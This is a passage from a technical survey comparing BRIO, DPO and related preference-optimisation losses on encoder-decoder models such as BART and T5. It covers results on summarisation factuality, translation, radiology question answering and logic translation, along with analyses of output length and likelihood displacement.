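Most of the improvement came in the first round of RPO, but the engineers also switched from 160,000 pairs to 300,000 for that round, and the report includes no run that continues DPO on the larger set. The humour experiment has the same flaw. RPO does add a signal that DPO lacks, the size of the difference in quality, whereas BRIO with one pair per source uses only which output is preferred, as DPO does.

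Other methods choose training pairs to suit each stage. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) first runs DPO without the pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart, then uses the resulting model as the reference model for PPO. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) splits DPO into two phases and, in the first, compares only the best problem-solving strategy with each alternative. It argues that a single phase would waste updates on ordering the poorer strategies.

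### Adding the losses together

An engineer can also combine objectives by adding their losses in a single stage. BRIO already does this with its ranking loss and cross-entropy. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) does something similar for translation:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log P(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log P(y_l \mid x)\bigr) - \log P(y_w \mid x).$$

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), drop DPO's reference model from the first term of their loss. They justify this with a proof that the result is an upper bound on DPO's loss. But the proof assumes a reference model that gives every winner a probability of 1. Every loser would then have a probability of 0, which makes the constant in the bound infinite, so the experiments are a better reason to use CPO than the proof is.

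They trained ALMA, a decoder-only translation model with 13 billion parameters, on about 22,000 pairs covering ten translation directions. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, chose the best and worst of three translations: ALMA's own, GPT-4's and the human reference. The same metrics then scored the trained models:

| Training | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
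|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Cross-entropy on the winner | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO plus cross-entropy | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

The clearest case of two objectives working better together is translation from English, where each loss slightly lowered quality on its own but the combination raised KIWI-XXL by about 2 points. Removing the reference model made no difference to translation into English and added 1 point to translation from English. According to Xu and colleagues, a gap of that size on KIWI-XXL agrees with human judgement about 75% of the time. They used the standard β of 0.1 for DPO, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap between DPO and the combined losses.

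The advantage over DPO was much smaller in a later experiment. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, trained TowerInstruct 7B, another decoder-only translation model, on 18,000 pairs. Their comparison also shows whether it is better to add cross-entropy to DPO or to run it first:

| Training | COMET, from English | COMET, into English |
|---|---|---|
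| None | 84.32 | 82.77 |
| Cross-entropy on the winner | 84.26 | 82.79 |
| DPO | 84.64 | 83.05 |
| Cross-entropy, then DPO | 84.85 | 83.18 |
| DPO plus cross-entropy | 84.99 | 83.16 |
| CPO | 85.05 | 83.14 |

The last three rows are practically the same, so here it didn't matter whether the two losses ran in sequence or together.

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) found a small advantage in training with cross-entropy before IPO rather than alongside it. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared penalty. They preferred machine translations that a person had corrected over the uncorrected versions, and started from a model that had not yet learned to follow translation instructions. On English-to-Russian, XCOMET-XXL was 72.9 for IPO alone, 93.7 for IPO plus cross-entropy, and 94.4 for cross-entropy followed by IPO. Using cross-entropy both before and alongside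 IPO gave 94.8. Most of the gain from adding cross-entropy came from teaching the model to translate at all, whereas BART and T5 have already learned their task by the time BRIO or DPO begins.

Cross-entropy made almost no difference when Liu, Zhao and colleagues added it to a hinge loss on T5, perhaps because T5 was training on its own samples. In ALMA's data, most of the preferred translations came from GPT-4 or a human translator, so the model could learn something new from them. The Nemotron engineers give a similar reason for their cross-entropy term, since their pairs did not come from the model they were training.

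More recent work uses cross-entropy mainly as a safeguard. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) adds it to SimPO because SimPO alone sometimes made the model's output deviate. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) applies it to outputs without preference labels as a baseline for its own method, but this treats them all as good examples. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) uses DPO on pairs with a clear winner, then cross-entropy on close pairs, where DPO is less stable. Cross-entropy can also hurt, as it did with ORPO.

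Adding a cross-entropy loss on the winners is therefore an easier first experiment for improving a DPO run on BART than adding a separate BRIO stage, provided that the winners are worth imitating.

### A fair test of stacking

To find out whether BRIO and DPO complement each other, an experimenter would need to give every model the same total training. Starting from the same BART model after cross-entropy training, the main runs could be:

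| First 10 epochs | Next 10 epochs | What the run controls for |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | DPO, same reference model | Longer training |
| DPO | DPO, new reference model | The looser tie to the starting model |
| BRIO | BRIO | Longer training with BRIO |
| Cross-entropy | DPO | The cross-entropy inside BRIO |
| BRIO | DPO | – |
| DPO | BRIO | – |

A single 20-epoch DPO run at half the usual β would test the prediction from the algebra. Stacking is useful only if one of the last two rows beats all the others, including this extra run.

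All runs should use the same pairs in both stages. If the critic judges new outputs halfway through, it should make the same number of judgements for every model. The learning rate should restart at the midpoint in every run, because a restart could help by itself. Each loss needs its own tuning on separate validation data, with the same number of trials. Scoring the models after each stage would show how much the first stage had achieved, which is missing from the humour results.

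Differences this small require several random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, so chance variation could easily hide a 4-point gain or produce a false one. With five seeds per row, the standard error falls to about 1.3. The six rows and the extra run would then take 35 training runs, which is feasible for a model with 400 million parameters. People, or at least a language model other than the critic, should judge the results.

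## Results of each objective on separate generation tasks

Most other studies that train encoder-decoder models on ranked or paired outputs use only one of the two objectives. They show how well BRIO or DPO works on a particular task, but not which is better, because their starting models, pairs and measures all differ. One translation study is a partial exception, since it trains the same small model with losses closely related to both.

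### BRIO with a factuality critic

BRIO originally scored summaries with ROUGE, which does not measure whether the article supports them. In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept BRIO's loss but tried two replacements for ROUGE, both of which compare the summary with the article. BARTScore, as used here, measures how probable the summary is given the article. DAE checks whether the article supports the grammatical links between words in the summary, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and scores the summary by its least supported link.

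BART was trained on CNN/DailyMail and PEGASUS on XSum, using 1,000 articles each, and a further version of each model was trained with ROUGE as the critic. In the human evaluation, a summary counted as factual only if the article contained everything in it. Relevance was scored from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Critic | Factual summaries | Relevance | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE | 76% | 4.17 | 45.75 |
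| CNN/DailyMail | BARTScore | 99% | 3.96 | 41.07 |
| CNN/DailyMail | DAE | 99% | 4.04 | 42.20 |
| XSum | ROUGE | 38% | 3.25 | 47.28 |
| XSum | BARTScore | 51% | 3.50 | 41.85 |
| XSum | DAE | 50% | 3.29 | 44.38 |

The evaluation covered 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 200 XSum articles. With these sample sizes, the gains in factuality are between 2.4 and 5 standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of articles. The ROUGE scores fell below those of the original BART and PEGASUS models, so the summaries overlapped less with the reference texts. A summary can easily be factual if it copies sentences from the article. Copying may explain part of the near-perfect result on CNN/DailyMail, but the comparison did not measure it.

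All these models use BRIO's loss, so the experiment isolates the effect of the critic and doesn't test whether DPO would learn as much from the same metrics. Chern and colleagues also chose an unusual margin, setting λ to 1 because they reasoned that the weight on the ranking loss already controls its strength. If they kept BRIO's length exponent of 2 for CNN/DailyMail, the hinge loss for a 60-token summary would reach zero only if its log-probability were 3,600 higher than that of the next-ranked candidate. This would almost never happen, so training would keep trying to widen the gap between almost every pair.

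### Reference texts that the article doesn't support

The low factuality of the ROUGE-trained models may be due to the reference texts. *BRIDO* measures factuality with QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scored 80.6 out of 100, BRIO 65.9 and the reference texts only 48.6. These references are highlights that news sites write to accompany an article, and they can contain facts that the article's text lacks. The highlights of an opinion piece, for instance, may begin with the author's name, which the dataset stores nowhere else. BRIO made BART less faithful to the article by moving it closer to such texts.

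GPT-4 graded consistency with the article on a scale from 1 to 5 and scored BRIO slightly above its starting models, whereas QAFactEval scored it below them. QAFactEval gives higher scores to copied text, and BRIO copies less than BART, so part of BRIO's drop may come from the metric.

BRIDO scores a candidate $y_i$ by its average ROUGE similarity $R$ to the other $N-1$ candidates, with the reference text $y^*$ as an optional extra voter of weight $w$:

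$$\text{score}(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1+w}\left(\sum_{j\ne i} R(y_i, y_j) + w\,R(y_i, y^*)\right).$$

BRIDO is based on the idea that candidates tend to agree on facts from the article but invent different details. This fails when a model makes the same mistake in most of its candidates. The first version of BRIDO does not use the reference text, and the tuned version gives it half the total weight.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval | CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 | XSum, QAFactEval | XSum, GPT-4 |
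|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.6 | 4.42 | 20.3 | 3.62 |
| BRIO | 65.9 | 4.45 | 19.0 | 3.68 |
| BRIDO, first version | 75.5 | 4.55 | 20.4 | 3.80 |
| BRIDO, tuned | 70.6 | 4.62 | 20.3 | 3.91 |

GPT-4 rated the tuned version of BRIDO 6.25% above BRIO on XSum and 3.82% above it on CNN/DailyMail, but several settings changed along with the ranking. With those settings held fixed, ranking summaries by their similarity to one another scored higher than ranking them by similarity to the reference text. The gain was 0.12 points on XSum, about half the full improvement, and 0.06 on CNN/DailyMail, about a third. No people rated the summaries, and the results from the two automatic measures conflict on whether the tuning helped on CNN/DailyMail. BRIO is the only trained model compared with BRIDO, so these results also concern the choice of critic.

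### DPO on a summariser's own mistakes

DPO can also improve factuality, and may not need a critic to do so. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) had a model summarise each source twice, once by beam search and once by random sampling. They always treated the beam search summary as the preferred one, because sampling produces more unsupported statements on average.

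Their main models are decoder-only, but they also trained BART on XSum. Its AlignScore, a learned estimate of how well the source supports a text, rose from 61.9 to 66.4 out of 100, while ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 35.8. The gain is modest, since the original BART reached 67.8 without further training when a decoding rule favoured tokens likely to lead to a faithful summary. Using that rule's summaries as the preferred examples in DPO training raised the score to 68.9.

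A fixed rule for choosing the winner mislabels many pairs, because beam search is better only on average. In May 2026, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, replaced the rule with two cheap metrics:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of a source, either the two best outputs of beam search or the best one and a greedy output.
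2. One metric measures how similar the summary's sentences are in meaning to the source's. The other, SummaC, estimates whether the source implies them.
3. A program keeps the pair only if both metrics prefer the same summary. For BART, this removes about 29% of the pairs.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

They also applied Choi and colleagues' rule to the same kinds of pairs. The table gives BART's AlignScore on XSum, which was 61.9 before training:

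| Two summaries in each pair | Similarity | Beam search's best always wins | Two metrics decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best of beam search | 0.94 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Beam search and greedy | 0.83 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Beam search and random sample | 0.35 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

With reliable labels, BART learned far more from similar pairs than from dissimilar ones. This may be because the probabilities of any opening words the two summaries share cancel in DPO's margin, so training acts only on the text from the first difference onwards. In a similar pair, that difference may be a wrong name or number. With unreliable labels, this focus is harmful because the model learns the wrong detail as readily as the right one. Choi and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained the decoder-only GPT-J on pairs of beam search and greedy outputs.

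The filter also matters, at least on XSum. With the two best beam search outputs, BART scored 71.4 using the similarity metric alone, 79.7 using SummaC alone, and 78.5 using both without the filter. Removing cases where the two metrics disagreed added 8 points. On TL;DR, the Reddit dataset, every variant scored between 91 and 95, and the filter made no difference.

BART gained more than any of the larger models:

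| Model | Architecture | XSum, before | XSum, after | TL;DR, before | TL;DR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, 0.4 billion parameters | Encoder-decoder | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | Decoder-only | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Decoder-only | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | Decoder-only | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

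Most of the larger models had less room to improve than BART, and Ye and colleagues trained only small adapters for them but updated all of BART's parameters, so BART's larger gains don't mean that encoder-decoder models respond better to DPO. GPT-J is the most informative comparison because it started slightly below BART on XSum and still gained 8.6 points less, but the difference in training affects this comparison too.

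The gains in factuality also did not make the summaries better overall. GPT-4o mini compared 500 summaries from each dataset on accuracy, informativeness and readability. It preferred the DPO-trained BART to the original in 51.4% of cases on XSum and 47.2% on TL;DR, both within the range of chance. Its explanations mentioned that the DPO models tended to leave out details that the rival summaries included. BART may therefore have become more accurate partly by including less information. AlignScore and SummaC may also make the same mistakes, since both judge whether parts of the source imply the summary.

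DPO's factuality results can't be compared with BRIO's because the models and measures differ. On XSum, the BRIO studies trained PEGASUS and the DPO studies trained BART. Even measures with the same name don't match. Choi and colleagues give the original BART a BARTScore of −1.80 on XSum, and Ye and colleagues give it −3.69, although both report an AlignScore of 61.9. It is also unclear whether Ye and colleagues used the standard DPO loss, because the formula they print has no reference model. This may be shorthand, but if their code follows the formula, the method is closer to the first term of CPO.

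### Answers from radiology reports

DPO also works when a question has one correct answer. Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, trained T5 models to answer questions about radiology reports, such as whether a scan shows kidney stones, by quoting the relevant words. The preferred answer in each pair is the dataset's own answer, so all the new information comes from the rejected answers.

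They made the losing answers in two ways. In the model-based method, they trained a T5 model on half of the training questions, had it answer all of them, and collected its wrong answers, then repeated this with the other half. In the rule-based method, a program altered the correct answer, for example by cutting it short, extending it or replacing it with the answer to another question. The first method gave about 3,300 pairs for T5 and the second about 3,700.

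The F1 scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer on the test set:

| Training | T5-large | T5-3B | Flan-T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.10 | 72.29 | 76.38 |
| DPO, model's own errors | 71.62 | 74.29 | 77.48 |
| DPO, rule-based errors | 71.36 | 74.03 | 77.40 |
| DPO, both | 71.20 | 75.18 | 77.41 |

Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained further on many tasks with instructions, gained about 1 F1 point from DPO, while T5-3B gained 2 to 3 and T5-large almost nothing. On exact match, a stricter measure, no DPO model differed from its starting model by more than 1.5 points. With 894 test questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.4 points if the models' errors are independent, so these results are compatible with no effect. Longer training is unlikely to explain the F1 gains, because the cross-entropy stage had used a validation set to pick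 its best checkpoint.

Results generally improved as the researchers raised the number of pairs from 500 to 2,000. They also varied how wrong the losing output in each pair had to be. Allowing up to 90% overlap with the correct answer worked better than requiring less than 70% or 50%. As with the factual summaries, outputs that were almost right were useful as losing examples once the labels were reliable.

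Al Nahian and Kavuluru then trained the model on its own errors with IPO, RSO, and KTO, three alternatives to DPO. KTO learns from single outputs marked good or bad.

| Loss | T5-3B, F1 | Flan-T5-3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.29 | 77.48 |
| IPO | 73.41 | 76.79 |
| KTO | 74.24 | 77.20 |
| RSO | 74.31 | 77.24 |

The differences are under 1 point. The last row could be the most relevant to BRIO, but the paper does not define its RSO loss. Liu, Zhao and colleagues introduced the name RSO for their method of sampling pairs, and they also tested a hinge loss computed relative to the reference model. If RSO means that hinge loss here, its near-tie with DPO is consistent with their T5 experiments, where the two losses also differed little.

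The comparison does not include BRIO's full training method, which would suit this task less well. Most wrong answers have no natural order beyond their overlap with the right one, so a ranked list of 16 answers would add little to a set of pairs.

### Translation into first-order logic

Ranked candidates are a more natural fit for tasks where no reference exists but a program can test outputs. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* applies BRIO to such a task. A T5-base model with 220 million parameters translates each sentence of an argument separately into a logical formula. A theorem prover then tries to derive the conclusion from the premises. The prover fails if, for example, one formula uses "ash" and another uses "ashCloud" for the same thing, even when each is a fair translation.

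T5 generates 16 formulas for every sentence, and the prover tries the possible combinations. A formula's score is the number of successful proofs that use it, or −1 if it contains a syntax error. BRIO trains T5 to rank the formulas by this score. The process repeats for five rounds, with new formulas each time.

The table gives the percentage of test arguments for which the prover succeeded. The first two columns of figures use only T5's first choice for each sentence. The next two allow any combination of its 16 candidates, and the last allows one fixed candidate per sentence, chosen with hindsight.

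| Dataset | First choice, before | First choice, after | Any of 16, before | Any of 16, after | Best fixed choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 5.6 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| eQASC | 2.6 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| e-SNLI | 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 36.1 | 24.0 |

The first-choice results beat those of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that scored between 1.1% and 2.9% with five examples in its prompt. But the absolute numbers are low, and the gain on EntailmentBank is about 7 more successful proofs out of 408.

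BRIO improved the set of candidates much more than T5's choice among them. After training, a perfect selector could have succeeded four to six times as often as T5's first choice. This is surprising for a ranking objective, but it fits the summarisation results, in which BRIO still got much of the order among 16 candidates wrong. T5 did become more consistent: before training, it used the predicate "CausesCycles" with two arguments in some formulas and three in others, but after five rounds it wrote "CauseCycles", always with two arguments.

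The researchers chose BRIO but note that other losses could use the same scores. They did not train T5 with DPO, or with cross-entropy on the successful formulas alone, so the gain could come from the prover's feedback and the five rounds of new candidates as much as from BRIO. The starting model had also been trained on different sentences, so some of the improvement may reflect training on the new ones. However, a model trained on one of the three datasets also improved on the other two, which suggests that it learned more than the vocabulary of its training set.

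### Machine translation with both kinds of loss

The humour experiment is one of the few that trained one encoder-decoder model with both kinds of objective. *Contrastive Preference Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also compared list versions of both, using a standard Transformer with 60 million parameters, already trained from scratch to translate German, Russian or French into English.

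For each training sentence, the model wrote eight translations, and BLEU ranked them. The researchers kept every second one and put the reference translation on top, which made a list of five. They then trained four models:

- The first uses BRIO's ranking loss with its growing margins, plus cross-entropy. Unlike BRIO's, the scores in the printed formula are plain sums.
- The second uses the list version of DPO alone.
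- The third adds cross-entropy to the list version of DPO.
- The fourth is a hybrid that also gives DPO a stopping rule like BRIO's.

With $s_k$ as DPO's implicit reward for the translation in place $k$, the ranking part of the hybrid is in effect

$$L = -\sum_{k} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_k} + \sum_{j>k} I_{kj}\, e^{s_j}}.$$

The switch $I_{kj}$ is 1 until the better translation's log-probability exceeds the worse one's by $(j-k)\lambda$, and 0 from then on. With λ at 0.1, the switch turns off once a translation is only about 11% more probable than the one ranked just below it. DPO's scores therefore set how strongly the hybrid trains on each pair until the model's own probabilities reach the required margin.

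The averages below cover five test sets, two of them from domains unlike the training data. COMET is a learned metric of translation quality.

| Training | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 74.7 |
| BRIO-type hinge plus cross-entropy | 31.8 | 74.9 |
| List DPO alone | 0.1 | 34.3 |
| List DPO plus cross-entropy | 31.9 | 74.9 |
| Hybrid | 32.2 | 75.0 |

Training with DPO alone left the model unusable, but DPO with an added cross-entropy term performed as well as the hinge loss. This is the clearest evidence from an encoder-decoder model that the cross-entropy term can matter more than the choice between DPO's ranking loss and BRIO's.

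But the collapse is not typical of DPO, which worked without cross-entropy on BART and T5 in the experiments above and in Google's tests on Reddit summaries and dialogue. He et al. tried a β as high as 5, so too weak a tie to the starting model is unlikely to be the only cause. Too high a learning rate is a more likely cause. They describe a typical configuration for training a translation model and mention no separate rate for DPO. Rates for training a Transformer from scratch are often hundreds of times higher than the 10⁻⁶ that Rafailov et al. used. Placing the reference translation at the top of every list could also have contributed, since the model may have given it a low probability to begin with.

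The near-tie between the hinge and DPO with cross-entropy is also weaker evidence than it looks. He and colleagues gave the ranking loss a weight of only 0.1, so both models were trained mostly with cross-entropy. They chose that weight based on the hybrid's results, which may have given the hybrid an advantage. The hybrid's lead of about 0.4 BLEU is small, but it appeared on all five test sets. It suggests that ignoring pairs already ranked correctly by a sufficient margin, as BRIO does, could improve DPO. An engineer could test this on BART in a single training run.

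### Translation with decoder-only models

Two other translation studies used decoder-only models, so their results provide little direct evidence about BART or T5, but their sources of pairs would work with any architecture.

The first, *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, uses the same principle as BRIDO. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled several translations of each sentence and scored each translation by its average similarity to the others, using the learned metric BLEURT. Picking the top-scoring translation, known as minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, is an established method, but it is slow because it needs many samples for every sentence. They used the scores to make DPO pairs instead. Training on these pairs raised the COMET score of the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ-mt with beam search from 77.0 to 78.7 on Chinese-to-English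 news. MBR decoding with 32 samples had reached 78.3.

Yang and colleagues also show how badly the usual β can fail. These results come from a different selection of pairs:

| β | BLEURT (the critic) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

At 0.1, the model wrote repetitive translations that BLEURT still scored highly, so choosing a model by BLEURT alone would have selected one of the worst in the table. Training on pairs of the best and worst translations gave BLEURT scores of 63.3 to 63.9, compared with 60.4 to 62.5 for all pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The best choice of pairs therefore also differs from BRIO's, which uses the full ranking.

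The second source is the translators' corrections that Berger and colleagues used, which need no critic because the corrected version is better by construction. For English-to-German, cross-entropy training on the corrected versions from 7,000 corrections raised XCOMET-XXL from 94.8 to 97.0, and following it with IPO raised the score to 97.5. That last gain is small, and it is a result for IPO rather than DPO itself. For Russian, translators had left 57% of the translations unchanged, so these offered no contrast to learn from.

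### Gains by task

The table gives each gain against the study's own baseline. "BRIO-type" marks a loss that differs from BRIO's in length normalisation.

| Task | Model | Objective | Signal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, CNN/DailyMail | BART | BRIO | BARTScore or DAE | Factual summaries 76% → 99%, against BRIO with ROUGE |
| News summaries, XSum | PEGASUS | BRIO | BARTScore or DAE | Factual summaries 38% → 50–51%, against BRIO with ROUGE |
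| News summaries, CNN/DailyMail | BART | BRIO | Similarity to other candidates and the reference text | GPT-4 consistency 4.45 → 4.62, against BRIO with ROUGE |
| News summaries, XSum | PEGASUS | BRIO | Similarity to other candidates and the reference text | GPT-4 consistency 3.68 → 3.91, against BRIO with ROUGE |
| News summaries, XSum | BART | DPO | Beam search preferred to sampling | AlignScore 61.9 → 66.4 |
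| News summaries, XSum | BART | DPO | Two metrics that agree | AlignScore 61.9 → 86.6 |
| Reddit summaries, TL;DR | BART | DPO | Two metrics that agree | AlignScore 84.9 → 94.2 |
| Radiology questions | T5-3B | DPO | Correct answer preferred to wrong ones | F1 72.3 → 75.2 |
| Radiology questions | Flan-T5-3B | DPO | Correct answer preferred to wrong ones | F1 76.4 → 77.5 |
| First-order logic | T5-base | BRIO | Theorem prover | Successful proofs up 1.8 to 4.2 points |
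| Translation into English | 60-million-parameter Transformer | BRIO-type hinge plus cross-entropy | BLEU | BLEU 31.5 → 31.8 |
| Translation into English | 60-million-parameter Transformer | List DPO plus cross-entropy | BLEU | BLEU 31.5 → 31.9 |
| Chinese-to-English translation | BLOOMZ-mt (decoder-only) | DPO | Similarity to other samples | COMET 77.0 → 78.7 |
| English-to-German translation | Tower-Base (decoder-only) | IPO after cross-entropy | Translators' corrections | XCOMET-XXL 97.0 → 97.5, against cross-entropy alone |

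## What each objective does to length, probability and ranking ability

A model's task score can improve even if its outputs grow longer, the winners in its training pairs become less probable, or many losers remain more probable than the winners. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell how training changed the model. Most measurements of these effects come from decoder-only models trained with DPO. The same algebra applies to BART and T5, but the effects may differ in size.

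### Length

Raising every token's log-probability by the same amount adds more to DPO's summed score for a long output than for a short one. When the preferred outputs are longer, DPO's margin can therefore grow even if the model learns nothing about quality. Averaging DPO's log-ratio over the tokens removes this bias, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, gives that as its reason for averaging. Its β is 5, which for 50-token outputs matches a β of 0.1 with plain sums. Averaging requires a larger β. When *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added length normalisation to its own variant of DPO, which in effect lowered β, results on two chat benchmarks got clearly worse.

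Averages have a weakness too, because predictable padding raises them. If a 20-token output has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token, adding five very predictable tokens at −0.1 each lowers the sum from −18 to −18.5 but raises the average to −0.74. A beam search that compares averages therefore favours padding, unless training has made padded outputs less probable.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured length growth on Pythia 2.8B, a decoder-only model. Winners in the training data were only slightly longer than losers, at 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for Reddit summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for Anthropic's dialogues. After DPO training, the model's outputs were about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower β made them longer still. This growth is hard to predict from the training pairs. *Reward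 Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the training data, but substantially on the trained model's own outputs.

To correct the bias, Park and colleagues subtract a cost κ per token from the reward and repeat DPO's derivation. With $m$ as DPO's usual margin, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(m + \kappa\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\bigr).$$

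If the winner is longer, its length already accounts for part of the choice, so the model learns less from the pair. With κ at 0.01 and a difference of 40 tokens, the pair's starting weight falls from 0.50 to 0.40 if the winner is longer and rises to 0.60 if it is shorter.

Park and colleagues' length correction brought output lengths close to those of the starting model without significantly changing win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Raising β to 0.5 also shortened the outputs, but at the same length the corrected models won nearly 20% more often on dialogues and nearly 15% more often on summaries. But the correction can go too far. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model by 96 tokens and those of an 8-billion-parameter one by 68. Park and colleagues' method removed 77% to 89% of the increase but left the models with a slight preference for the shorter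 answer.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, start from SimPO's average log-probabilities and add a margin that depends on length. Their method, LMPO, computes

$$M = (1-p_w)\bigl(1-(p_w-p_l)^5\bigr), \qquad p = \exp\left(\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|}\cdot\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2|y|}\right).$$

Suppose one output has 60 tokens and the other has 20, and both average −0.8 per token. $M$ is 0.41 if the longer output is the winner and 0.80 if the shorter one is. The loss standardises these values and requires a larger lead when $M$ is high, so training pushes harder when the winner is the shorter output.

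They trained four decoder-only chat models. The table shows how much the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew or shrank compared with the starting model:

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +37% | +8% | +73% | −2% |
| SLiC | +41% | +25% | +68% | −6% |
| CPO | +69% | +94% | +173% | +13% |
| SimPO | +67% | +40% | +99% | −7% |
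| LMPO | +25% | +12% | +75% | −7% |

SimPO produced longer answers than DPO in three of the four cases, so a length-normalised loss doesn't guarantee short outputs. LMPO's answers were shorter than SimPO's in the same three cases and about as good after correction for length. But LMPO didn't control length reliably. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Llama base model averaged 1,114 tokens with LMPO, 877 with SimPO and 563 with DPO.

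Encoder-decoder models can also produce longer outputs after training. T5's Reddit summaries grew from 24 to 41 words when Zhao and colleagues trained it on human preference pairs, and BART's humorous paraphrases lengthened more with BRIO than with DPO. The BART result is less surprising given the SimPO results, since BRIO also uses length-normalised scores. With either loss, engineers should compare the lengths of outputs generated before and after training, especially if the critic gives long answers higher scores.

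### How a winner can lose probability

DPO trains a model to widen the gap between winner and loser, and a gap can widen while both become less probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO update of size $c$ changes them by about

$$\Delta \log P(y_w) \approx c\,\bigl(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\bigr), \qquad \Delta \log P(y_l) \approx c\,\bigl(g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\bigr).$$

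The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same change to the network would raise both outputs, for instance because they share many words. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the product is 5, an update with $c = 1$ lowers the winner by 1 and the loser by 4, so the winner's lead still grows by 3.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this fall in the winners' probability "likelihood displacement". To study it in a simple setting, they trained decoder-only models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more probable.

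The cause lies in how a network chooses a token. It compares its internal state with a vector for each token, and training on this pair moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Imagine that the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number stands for agreement. The difference is (1, 0), which points towards agreement because "No" is less negative than "Never". Moving the state by that amount has this effect:

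| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 29.5% |
| Never | 5% | 0.6% |
| Yes | 10% | 69.8% |

"No" is now 46 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has improved. But the most probable answer is the opposite of the one that training on the pair was meant to encourage.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues sum the internal states over all tokens of the winner, $H_w$, and of the loser, $H_l$. Their similarity score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. They confirmed this by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The edit distance between the two texts did not predict the fall, so selecting pairs with different wording, as Ravi and colleagues did for BART, may not prevent it.

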